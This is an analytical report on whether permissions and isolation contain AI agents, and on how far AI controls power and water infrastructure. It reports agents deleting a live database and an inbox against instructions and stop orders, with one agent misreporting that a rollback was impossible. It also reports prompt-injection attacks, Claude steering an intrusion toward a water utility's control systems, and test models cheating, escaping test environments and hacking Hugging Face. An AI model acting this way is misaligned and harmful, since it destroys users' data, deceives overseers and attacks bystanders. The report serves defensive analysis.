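The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated the effect of never fixing MCAS at more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly, which the committee's staff considered far too optimistic. If only 90 out of 100 did, and crashes and deaths rose in proportion to the incorrect responses, there would be more than 150 crashes and 29,000 deaths.

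No regulator would have let that happen, because each crash was obvious, and investigators linked the two accidents within days. Ngo's "normal mechanisms" eventually worked, but they failed after the first crash. The FAA already knew about MCAS and left the planes in service, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more over the next five months. The harm was limited mainly because the planes crashed one at a time.

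Knight's $460 million loss was about a third of the $1.4 billion minimum that Stix and colleagues set for a loss of control. If the router had kept losing money at the same rate for the full six-and-a-half-hour trading day, the total would have been about $4 billion. Knight had trouble meeting its capital requirements after the actual loss, so it would probably have failed long before then and left other firms with some of the losses. That could have caused a serious financial shock, but exchanges and other brokers could also have cut Knight off.

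The CrowdStrike outage most resembled a catastrophe because it struck many essential services at once. Luck helped limit its effects. The program tried to read memory that it shouldn't have, which crashed the computer but left the files on its disk intact. Software with kernel access can also alter or delete files, so a different fault, or an attacker who gained control of the update system, could have destroyed data on the same 8 million machines. Hospitals, water companies and power companies might then have needed weeks or months to recover, and many people could have died as a result. This could happen without general-purpose AI if the software had deep access to the computers, the same event triggered the failure on all of them, and customers had no alternative.

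None of the four systems controlled anything like a large dam or a nuclear weapon, so their record can't rule out a catastrophe caused by a single copy. The most harm a narrow system can do depends largely on what people connect to it.

It is much harder for narrow systems to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Technicians could repair the computers that CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed one by one, because nothing in the software counteracted the repairs.

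## Whether limited permissions contain a general-purpose model

Unlike CrowdStrike's faulty update, a general-purpose model with tools might get around the people and limits in its way. If limits on access hold, the harm a model can do depends mainly on what people let it reach. A water utility could then let a very capable model run its pumps, as long as the utility kept the model's access narrow. If capable models get past those limits, the choice of model could endanger even a utility that sets permissions carefully.

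Some agents have done damage with access they were given. Those cases can show whether narrower permissions would have helped, but not whether a capable model could get around them if it tried. Intrusions and security tests are better evidence of that.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using Replit's AI agent, which builds and runs software from written requests, to create an application. A little over a week in, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without approval.

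The agent had permission to run any command, including deletion, on the same copy of the database that the live application used. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, so Lemkin could only keep asking the agent to observe it. The agent was in the same position as the online shop's agent with an administrator account.

Narrower rights would almost certainly have prevented the loss. The agent could have worked on a separate development copy, with a person publishing each change to the live one. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised and said the company was introducing this separation and a mode in which the agent can discuss and plan but not change anything. A more obedient model might have kept to the freeze, but a separate copy protects the data even if the agent disobeys, misreads an instruction or makes a programming mistake.

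After the deletion, the agent wrote that a rollback could not recover the data. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, so the lasting damage was small. A user who believed the agent might have given up. People who use agents therefore need a way, such as the database's own log, to check what happened without relying on the agent.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer and acts without waiting for a request. It appeared in November 2025 and spread quickly in early 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that it is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life. It can then manage an inbox and calendar, run programs, browse the web and send messages through apps such as WhatsApp and Teams.

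In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, said that the AI agent OpenClaw had begun deleting Yue's email in bulk. Yue had told it to confirm before acting. Yue ordered it to stop from a phone, but this had no effect, so Yue had to run to the computer that hosted the agent.

OpenClaw had permission to delete mail. The rule that it confirm first was only an instruction to the model, like Lemkin's code freeze, and so were the orders to stop. An account that could read, sort and archive messages but not delete them would have prevented the loss. A cap on deletions would have made the loss trivial. If the mail service had let the agent delete at most 50 messages an hour and kept them in a bin for 30 days, an agent deleting five a second would have reached the cap after ten seconds, and Yue could have restored all 50.

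Other OpenClaw problems have little to do with how the model behaves. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, found hundreds of installations whose owners had left the administration page open to the internet. Anyone who found one could read every password and access key the agent used, along with months of private messages. They could also impersonate the owner or change what the owner saw of the agent's work. Giving the agents narrower permissions would not have closed these pages, but an intruder who found only a calendar key could have done much less.

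Security specialists advise people to isolate such agents. James Wilson, technology editor of the security programme Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that too many people install OpenClaw on a personal device without a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one) or strict rules about network traffic. This isolation protects the rest of the computer but not the accounts a user connects to the agent. Even inside a perfectly sealed virtual machine, OpenClaw could have emptied Yue's inbox, because it had permission to change the mailbox.

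Isolation can also leak information. The UK AI Security Institute ran the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted software. Despite initial precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. It did not escape, but information like this could help an agent deceive its operators.

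### Prompt injection

An agent can also misuse its permissions on behalf of an outsider. In a prompt injection, somebody places instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them instead of serving its user. The attack is possible because a language model receives both its user's request and the material as text, and can't reliably tell which parts are instructions. Ordinary software separates instructions from data more strictly, so a spreadsheet can store a customer's complaint without acting on the requests in it.

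A successful attacker can use whatever rights the agent has. The makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, were using an AI agent to sort problem reports from the public. According to Krebs on Security, an attacker hid an instruction in one of those reports in January 2026, then exploited several other weaknesses. As a result, OpenClaw was installed with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

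The sorting agent only needed to read and label reports. If it had not also had the right to install software, the attack would have failed at its first step. The owners of the affected computers were in a weaker position because they had given rights to Cline, and the compromised update passed those rights to an agent they had never chosen or configured. The security firm grith.ai compared this to a "confused deputy", the standard term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

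In a widely cited rule, the programmer Simon Willison describes an agent as vulnerable to data theft if it has a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that manages an ordinary email account meets all three conditions, since the inbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the agent can send replies. If the owner let the agent write drafts but not send them, and gave it no other way to reach the internet, an instruction hidden in an email could at worst produce a strange draft.

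Willison's rule covers theft but not damage. Yue's agent could have deleted the inbox with only one of the three features, access to the data, provided that the access included deletion. People who set up an agent therefore have to consider separately what it could reveal and what it could destroy.

An intruder can also get around an account's narrow rights by using an agent with broader access. The security firm Orca Security warns that intruders already inside a company's network can plant instructions where the company's agents will read them. Those agents often have trusted access that the intruders lack. A company may carefully limit each employee's account but still have one assistant that can read all the shared files and change the customer database.

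These cases favour the granted-control view. None of the agents had to be especially capable to cause harm, and in most cases somebody could have prevented it by removing a permission the task did not require. Permissions are harder to remove from OpenClaw than from the sorting agent, because an assistant that takes care of everything needs access to everything. Restricting it would take away much of what attracted its users.

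### The intrusion at Monterrey's water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations. One target, in January, was Monterrey's water and drainage utility. The security firm Gambit Security discovered the campaign and brought in Dragos, an industrial security company, to assess the threat to the utility's equipment. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports what Dragos found.

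The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for planning and technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models mainly to process stolen data. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program and kept revising it as the attacker reported back. Dragos did not consider the methods novel or particularly sophisticated, but the work took hours instead of the usual days or weeks.

While surveying the utility's internal network, Claude found a management interface for industrial control systems. The attacker had not asked it to look for operational technology. Claude classified the interface as valuable because of its connection to critical infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target. It then directed two rounds of automated login attempts, all of which failed, and the attacker moved on to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control system or could see into the utility's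 industrial operations.

General capability mattered here mostly because it gave Claude the knowledge to recognise what the interface was for. A narrow network-scanning program would have listed it among hundreds of other entries. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a bulletin from the water sector's security information service, notes that an attacker with no demonstrated expertise in industrial systems was pursuing one within hours of entering the office network. Utilities that relied on attackers not recognising such systems have lost part of their protection.

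But the limit on access held, even though the interface relied on a single password. One failed attempt can't establish that such limits usually hold, and a stolen or default password might have let the attacker in. The case does suggest that in January 2026, a capable model working for a determined person could not get past a password it didn't have through persuasion or reasoning alone.

A larger campaign from the same winter supports the same conclusion. Amazon's cloud division described a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills who used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries in five weeks. Krebs on Security reports that the attacker moved on to easier targets when they met better-defended systems. AI increased the number of victims, but basic precautions still protected the organisations that took them.

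### AISI's hardest simulated network

The strongest evidence that models are getting past limits comes from AISI's tests on simulated networks, called cyber ranges. Experts build a network of computers, services and weaknesses, and AISI measures how far a model can get through it without help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small, weakly defended company.

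On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest range. Zero Energy represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separately administered sections for corporate, management and research work. It also has encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and automatic protection on its computers. Unlike the earlier range, it has no route planted for an attacker to find.

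The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. Beyond that, AISI gave them only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research section.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

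Mathur reports the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. A perfect score over 12 runs leaves some uncertainty, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). The larger uncertainty is that every run used the same network, Zero Energy. The results show that the models can break into that network reliably, but not how many others they could break into.

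Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that made the task easier. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. No person or AI system was there to investigate alarms or disconnect intruders. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, although most organisations now depend on them.

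A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI describes this as beginning from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of whether it can get in.

Other conditions may have made the result an underestimate. AISI thinks the models could perform better with improved supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The range took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended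 organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports that he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

At $168 an attempt, an attacker can afford to fail often. If only one in 100 real companies fell to such an attempt, an attacker who tried all 100 would spend $16,800 for one success, much less than many companies would lose in the attack. The true cost would be higher, since the attacker would first have to get a foothold in each network and either get around the model's safeguards or use a model without them.

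People can avoid a developer's safeguards by using models that anyone can download. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that leading downloadable models performed about as well on cyberattack tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap lasted, people could download a model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities sometime in 2027. AISI cautions that the finding doesn't show whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

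The models got around permissions, such as who may log in to a research computer, but removing a capability altogether did hold in the tests. AISI ran Zero Energy without an internet connection, and it has not reported that any model reached a system outside the simulation. This is only weak evidence that such a barrier would hold against a model with a reason to cross it, because everything the models had been told to obtain was inside the network.

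### Two readings of the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Fortune (2026) reported that the operation involved tens of thousands of automated actions.

Some commentators concluded that the model's capabilities had overcome the limits placed on it. Fortune called the incident the kind of warning shot that safety researchers had predicted for years. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) described it as the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and successfully carrying out such an attack, and complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. The columnist discloses being engaged to an employee of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and has itself warned about such attacks.

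Vishal Misra of Columbia University and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne instead blamed the incident on lax security and negligence. According to Gulf News, Misra also said that no security engineer would ever have let the system run, and that the agents communicated with each other because OpenAI had rewarded them for doing so. Guerrero-Saade does not think the hack shows a super-capable AI going rogue.

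OpenAI's later account supports the charge of negligence. In August it published a technical report on the incident, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identified several warning signs in it that the company had missed or failed to act on. Before the break-in, OpenAI's models had already been exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. The company might have prevented the later escape if it had responded to the earlier ones. But the repeated escapes also suggest that an ordinary level of care was not enough to contain the models.

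### What each reading explains

Negligence explains most of what happened with agents that had access. Nobody had put a barrier in the way of Replit's agent or OpenClaw. Negligence also explains why the July incident happened in a test environment that had a route to the internet and where nobody had followed up on warnings. The failed attack at Monterrey fits this explanation too, because a password that the attacker didn't know was enough to keep Claude out of the control interface.

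Some of the test results are harder to explain by saying that the agents only did what people had trained them to do. AISI has found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyberattack ability. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra also carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Misra could reply that the training still caused this behaviour, which is probably true. But if training a model for one goal leads it to attack bystanders, the ordinary cause does little to reduce the danger to them.

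Capability best explains why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy while the two Astra models succeeded every time. All three faced the same network with no defenders. AISI's setup error probably doesn't account for the difference, because the misconfigured router was part of that network. The safeguards can't account for it either, because AISI had disabled them for all three models. This comparison is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in the dispute, because all three models had the same access.

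Careful setup lowers the risk of escape even when the model is more capable. Suppose the isolation of a test environment depends on 20 settings, and staff get each one wrong 2% of the time. The chance of at least one mistake is then about 33% (1 − 0.98^20). A model that can find and exploit 5% of such mistakes would escape about 2% of the time, while one that can exploit 95% would escape about 32% of the time. If staff made only a tenth as many mistakes, the better model's escape rate would fall to about 4%, still nearly twice the weaker model's rate before the improvement.

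On these invented numbers, most escapes require both negligence and capability, and a level of carelessness that is tolerable with a weaker model becomes dangerous with a more capable one. Defenders may be worse off in reality, because the calculation assumes that a perfectly configured environment has no flaws. In Zero Energy, the models did original security research to get past defences that the designers had set up deliberately.

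Negligence is also hard to treat as exceptional, because so many informed organisations have been guilty of it. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over 'unsanctioned actions' of frontier AI models* (2026) refers to incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped test conditions and hacked other organisations. AISI, whose job is to test dangerous models safely, disclosed that agents in one of its routine evaluations had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI had left the internet connected in that test, and has since changed its test environments but says that work remains.

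Most organisations have fewer specialists than these. The NCSC now advises them to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", to take offline any old systems they can't monitor, and to be ready to isolate a compromised system while keeping essential services running. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice is new. Gulf News notes that a company like Google could repair its software and build defences quickly, but that schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years. The same limit might therefore contain a capable model at Google but fail at a hospital.

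Better tests could narrow the disagreement. AISI plans a new version of Zero Energy with stronger isolation between its sections, and will start some models outside the network and others inside it. That should show how much the misconfigured router helped the models. Zero Energy had no security team that could notice an intruder and disconnect it. Adding one would test another kind of limit, since a team that disconnects an intruder quickly can contain it even if some permissions were set wrongly.

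## How far AI controls physical infrastructure today

AI can do the most damage where computers run physical equipment, so how much to worry about narrow systems depends on how much of that equipment AI runs. Published accounts suggest that AI in power grids mostly advises people. It acts by itself mainly at the edges of the grid, for example in controlling the heating of buildings and the electricity use of data centres. Automation without machine learning has opened valves and disconnected faulty power lines for decades. There is much less evidence about water than about electricity, and much of it comes from organisations describing their own projects.

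### Operational technology and the Purdue levels

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and run physical processes. It includes pump controllers and heating controls in buildings. A fault in OT can flood a street or put the wrong amount of a chemical into drinking water.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes where AI fits into such systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The document uses the Purdue Model, a common way of arranging an industrial site's devices and networks in levels, from the equipment that touches the process up to the business offices. The water-plant examples in this table are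 illustrations.

| Level | What it contains | In a water plant | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine sensor, pump motor | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process | Controller that keeps a tank at a set level | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep the process in a safe state |
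| 2: local supervision | Software and screens for overseeing a process | Control-room display of the filters | Models that warn operators of early equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Records and support for the whole operation | Database of past readings | Predictions of when equipment needs maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Billing, purchasing, email | Language models and agents that improve business processes, analysis of data for threats |

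According to the guidance, predictive machine-learning models typically run at levels 0 to 3, and large language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data that the plant exports. One likely reason is that some industrial processes need a response within a strict time limit, which, according to the guidance, AI systems may not meet.

The levels describe where software runs, not what it can change. A level 3 model that predicts when a bearing will wear out moves no equipment, while a much simpler model inside a level 1 controller may adjust a valve. A language model on the business network could also gain control of equipment if somebody gave it a login for the control system. Keeping the networks separate matters as much as which model is used, as the attempted login at Monterrey's water utility showed.

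Asking who makes the final decision is therefore more useful. An AI system may recommend an action to an operator, act by itself within limits that engineers have set and other equipment enforces, or act with no person approving what it does. The last two cases overlap, since most machines have some physical limit, but they differ in how much depends on the AI's judgement.

### AI that advises an operator

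In 2025, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid, described in detail an advisory AI system for managing outages. Owners of power lines and generators send CAISO a request each time they need to take equipment out of service for repairs. Staff check these requests against other records and work out how each outage would affect the grid. A mistake could lead them to plan the next day around a line that will not be available. CAISO handles hundreds of outages a day, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*.

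CAISO has tried out Genie, a tool built by the software company Open Access Technology International (OATI), for this work. Genie consists of several agents built on large language models. One reads the requests, including any free-form notes, and flags discrepancies using CAISO's dictionary of operational terms. Another looks for similar past outages, and others write nightly summaries. Operators can also ask questions in ordinary language, such as which requests could restrict a particular transmission route tomorrow. The software retrieves relevant records and procedures, and the model then uses them to answer and cites them, which makes fabricated answers less likely.

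Genie was still a trial in these accounts. In July 2025 CAISO's staff were testing four agents one at a time, and OATI aimed to make the tool available in the outage software by December. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write in CAISO's own account, *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, that operators will keep the final decision and the AI's suggestions will remain advisory. Abhimanyu Thakur, a vice president at OATI, told Latitude Media that California would become the first state to actively manage power outages with AI, though the tool helps people process requests rather than controlling the grid itself.

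Advice can still have a large effect. Thakur gave the example of an operator who has 200 outages to evaluate and uses a tool that picks out the three most important documents and the paragraphs that matter in them. An operator who reads only those three is trusting that the tool hasn't left out anything important. If a fourth document contains a warning that two lines must never be out of service together, the operator may approve both requests without seeing it.

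*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Australia's national science agency, describes how an attacker could exploit this kind of reliance. In its hypothetical case, a company that runs transmission lines uses an AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident reports and suppliers' notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, which leads the assistant to recommend a plausible but unsafe switching action. The operator is tired, short of time and facing many alarms, and accepts it, so the attacker has determined a decision that was formally the operator's. Citing sources does not prevent this, because the source itself is wrong.

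Other grid organisations also describe AI mainly as an aid to people. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as a way to give operators recommendations during critical moments. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, was cautious about its own experiments. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that the technology has enormous potential that "will not be fully realized overnight".

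Some of the more ambitious work is in laboratories. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is working with Amazon's cloud division on tools that combine a language model with knowledge of how electricity flows. The tools could help operators decide where to cut power during a wildfire, for example. Researchers will test different scenarios in the laboratory's own operations centre, where a wrong answer won't cause a blackout. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is also funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

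### AI that acts within fixed limits

AI already adjusts heating and cooling by itself in some commercial and industrial buildings. *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, from the US research organisation RAND, describes a system that does this to hold temperatures more efficiently. RAND says that such systems have started to come online in recent years.

Suppose an office manager lets an AI system keep the rooms anywhere between 19 and 23 degrees, and an ordinary thermostat takes over outside that range. The AI can heat the building at four in the morning, when electricity is cheap, but at worst it can waste money or make people slightly uncomfortable.

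Google applied the same idea to its data centres, where a cooling failure could damage equipment and interrupt services. In 2018 it announced that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several of them. The system used thousands of sensor readings to choose new settings every five minutes, and the local control system checked each instruction against safety limits before carrying it out. Operators could take back control at any time. Google gave the system control after gaining experience with an earlier version that only made recommendations.

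There is a clear incentive to let these systems act without a person approving each action. A RAND study modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that automatic control of buildings' heating and cooling more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Most of this benefit would disappear if a person had to approve every small adjustment in thousands of buildings, because nobody could keep up. But the result comes from a model of one week, and the benefits vary by use. In the same study, automatic control of wind turbines produced almost no savings.

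### AI that acts with no person approving

Some equipment has to act faster than a person can. When a tree falls on a power line, a protective relay detects the fault and disconnects the line within a fraction of a second. Relays have done this for decades without AI. Using a learned model to make the decision is newer. The guidance describes some modern local controllers that run small predictive models for tasks such as balancing loads, but it gives no examples of plants that use them.

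In a UK trial in December 2025, the startup Emerald AI worked with the energy company National Grid and the chipmaker NVIDIA to test software that reduces a data centre's electricity use when the grid is under strain. Under simulated strain, the software cut energy use by more than a third in under a minute and protected the most critical computing jobs, according to National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026). A response that fast is useful mainly if nobody has to approve it. National Grid Partners invests in Emerald AI, so it has an interest in the result.

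One data centre that wrongly cut its demand would be a minor nuisance. But suppose 100 data centres run the same software and each uses 30 megawatts. If a false signal made them all cut their use by a third at once, the grid would lose 1,000 megawatts of demand within a minute, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Generators would have to reduce their output just as quickly to match. The grid could be in trouble even if every site stayed within its own limits, because those limits don't depend on what the other 99 sites are doing.

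RAND's researchers found a different kind of interaction in thousands of simulations of a working power grid. As they gave AI to more of the grid's operators, the performance of the whole grid began to decline. The operators with AI chose from a much wider range of options, and those without it struggled to understand and respond to their unexpected moves. The simulations don't show how likely such trouble is in practice, but they suggest that testing each operator's system separately would not be enough.

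None of these accounts describes a learned model in sole charge of a power station, a regional grid or a water-treatment plant. The systems that act alone control building temperatures, the timing of electricity use or computing loads. On this evidence, it is premature to fear that narrow AI already holds the most dangerous controls, but more reasonable to fear that it could come to hold them, because suppliers are building AI into the equipment itself. According to the guidance, increasingly sophisticated devices will be able to modify how a process is controlled, and some OT devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work. A utility that buys a new controller could therefore acquire both an AI system and a new route for attackers.

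### How these systems fail

The guidance lists many ways AI can make a plant less safe. Model drift, where a model becomes less accurate because conditions change in ways its training data did not include, is one of the hardest to notice.

In a hypothetical example, a water plant adds chlorine to river water to kill germs. Organic matter in the water uses up some of the chlorine, and the rest protects the water on its way to people's taps. The operators want 0.5 milligrams per litre to remain. The reaction takes time, so a model predicts from the water's cloudiness and temperature how much chlorine the organic matter will use up. The software then adds that amount plus 0.5 milligrams per litre. This works well at first because the river in the training data was cloudiest when it carried the most organic matter.

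Then a landowner drains a peat bog upstream. Dissolved organic matter from the peat enters the river but hardly clouds it, so the model's prediction stays at 1.5 milligrams and the plant keeps adding 2.0. The amount the organic matter actually uses up rises by 0.05 milligrams a month. After eight months it reaches 1.9, which leaves only 0.1 to protect the water in the pipes, even though every pump and sensor still works and the model's calculation has not changed.

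A limit on the dose would not catch this. A controller that rejected doses outside 1 to 4 milligrams would still accept 2.0, which is a normal dose. The plant needs a sensor that measures the chlorine left after the reaction. If the plant were set to switch to a simpler rule when that measurement fell to 0.3, it would switch after four months, and the rule could raise the dose until the measurement recovered. Retraining the model on recent data might help for a while, but cloudiness would remain a poor guide to dissolved peat.

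The plant could also install software to detect drift, but the software would raise false alarms. Suppose it checks the plant every hour and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of the hours when nothing is wrong. It would produce about 88 false alarms a year (8,760 × 0.01). If the plant had two real faults that year and the software caught both, only about one alarm in 45 would be real. Staff would probably start to ignore the alarms, as Knight Capital's staff ignored the emails about its router. The guidance warns that alarm errors can distract operators and cause unnecessary shutdowns, and it asks plants to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

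Staff can also lose the skills they will need when the AI fails. After five years of automatic dosing, the invented plant's newest operators may never have set a dose by hand. The guidance recommends training staff to check the AI against other evidence, including their own senses and separate sensors. A technician at the plant could test a sample by hand every day, which would reveal the drift and keep the technician in practice.

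The remaining danger is that an attacker uses the AI to get around the plant's safety measures. The guidance warns that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, its model or the software around it to produce wrong results or bypass protections. An attacker who made the river look clearer than it was would cause the software to add too little chlorine, without touching the pump or breaking its access rules. A separate measurement of the chlorine left in the water would help here too, provided the attacker could not also alter it.

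### Language models and fallbacks

In its firmest position, the guidance states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. By "safety" the agencies mean physical safety, such as preventing a chemical release, not data security. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own in industrial settings, and a language model can invent a plausible but false answer.

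This warning does not rule out a tool like Genie, because a person decides what to do with its suggestions. But when that person has little time, as in the scenario Thapa and colleagues describe, informing a decision becomes closer to making it. Suppose an operator has two minutes to decide whether to open a tank, and the only information available is a language model's output that it is safe. The operator will probably open it. A rule against letting the model decide therefore protects people only if the operator has another way to check that output.

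The guidance also asks for arrangements that keep essential services running when the AI fails:

- Plants should be able to return an AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. They should set thresholds in advance for when this happens, for instance when the AI's accuracy falls too low.
- Active control by AI without a person involved should be limited, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.
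- Data should flow out of the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent way back in. This lets a model study the plant without becoming a path for attackers.
- Emergency plans should say how to bypass or replace the AI system, and buyers should insist that suppliers let them switch AI features off.

Most of these measures apply to any controller, narrow or general, and closely resemble those recommended by people who think the main danger is the control given to a system. Thapa and colleagues recommend a similar approach for general-purpose AI, called "bounded deployment", which limits a system's authority, its connections and the damage it can do.

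The fallbacks can also fail. Manual control works only if enough staff on shift still know how to do it. Conventional automation needs testing too, or staff may discover during an emergency that nobody has updated the old rule since engineers replaced the pumps. The guidance is also voluntary, so its existence doesn't show that any utility follows it.

### What the public record cannot show

Public information does not show how many utilities let AI act by itself. In Connecticut, Attorney General William Tong said the state's utilities were certainly using AI, but the public did not know how much. Tong and the state's consumer counsel petitioned the utility regulator to investigate each system, including how much human oversight it has, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

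On 17 September 2026, New York's regulator ordered utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The review covers gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). State officials called it one of the first efforts of its kind in the country, which suggests that most other states have nothing comparable. WXXI News gives inspecting facilities, modelling outages and serving customers as examples of current use. All three sound closer to advice than to control, but utilities may also use AI in ways the article doesn't mention.

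Surveys also leave unclear how much physical infrastructure AI controls. In a National Grid Partners survey, 78% of the utility innovation leaders who responded said they were deploying or operationalising at least one AI tool to manage demand for grid connections. That could be software that sorts connection requests from data centres, which controls nothing physical. The survey also found that 84% of organisations take more than a year to move a project from pilot to full rollout, up from 66% in 2024, so many of the trials companies announce are probably still some way from routine use.

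Suppliers' descriptions have a similar problem. The Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* sorts grid software into four groups. "Traditional" products show no evidence of AI, "emerging" ones have AI in development, "hybrid" ones connect to outside AI, and "native" ones have it built in. The laboratory compiled the data with AI tools and had its experts review the results. It warns that the results reflect suppliers' claims, which it has not tested and which marketing may exaggerate. The scale also measures how closely AI is built into a product, so a feature that ranks alarms and one that disconnects a power line could both count as native.

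Even a utility's own list of AI systems may be incomplete, because staff may use tools without approval or records, which Thapa and colleagues call "shadow AI". For example, an engineer might ask a public chatbot about a faulty controller and change a setting based on its answer, but no inventory would include the chatbot. Utilities also have a good reason not to publish everything, since network diagrams and equipment lists would help attackers. A regulator could collect such details in confidence and publish only totals, such as how many systems can change physical equipment without approval and how many plants have practised running without them.

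## Which AI systems the law covers

Regulators can demand details only about systems that a law covers, and lawmakers disagree about what to cover much as researchers disagree about risk. Some laws apply to companies that build very capable models, whatever their customers do with them. Others apply to particular uses, such as supplying water, even if the software is simple. Schwab and colleagues found that, across 20 jurisdictions, prohibitions addressed what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what AI can do. Only 22% of the provisions they studied were in binding law. Of the 20 jurisdictions, only the European Union legally required developers to evaluate their models.

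### The two tracks of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had only the risk categories. Parliament and the member states' governments later added the chapter on general-purpose models.

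The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models, give technical information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Developers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from attackers and report serious incidents.

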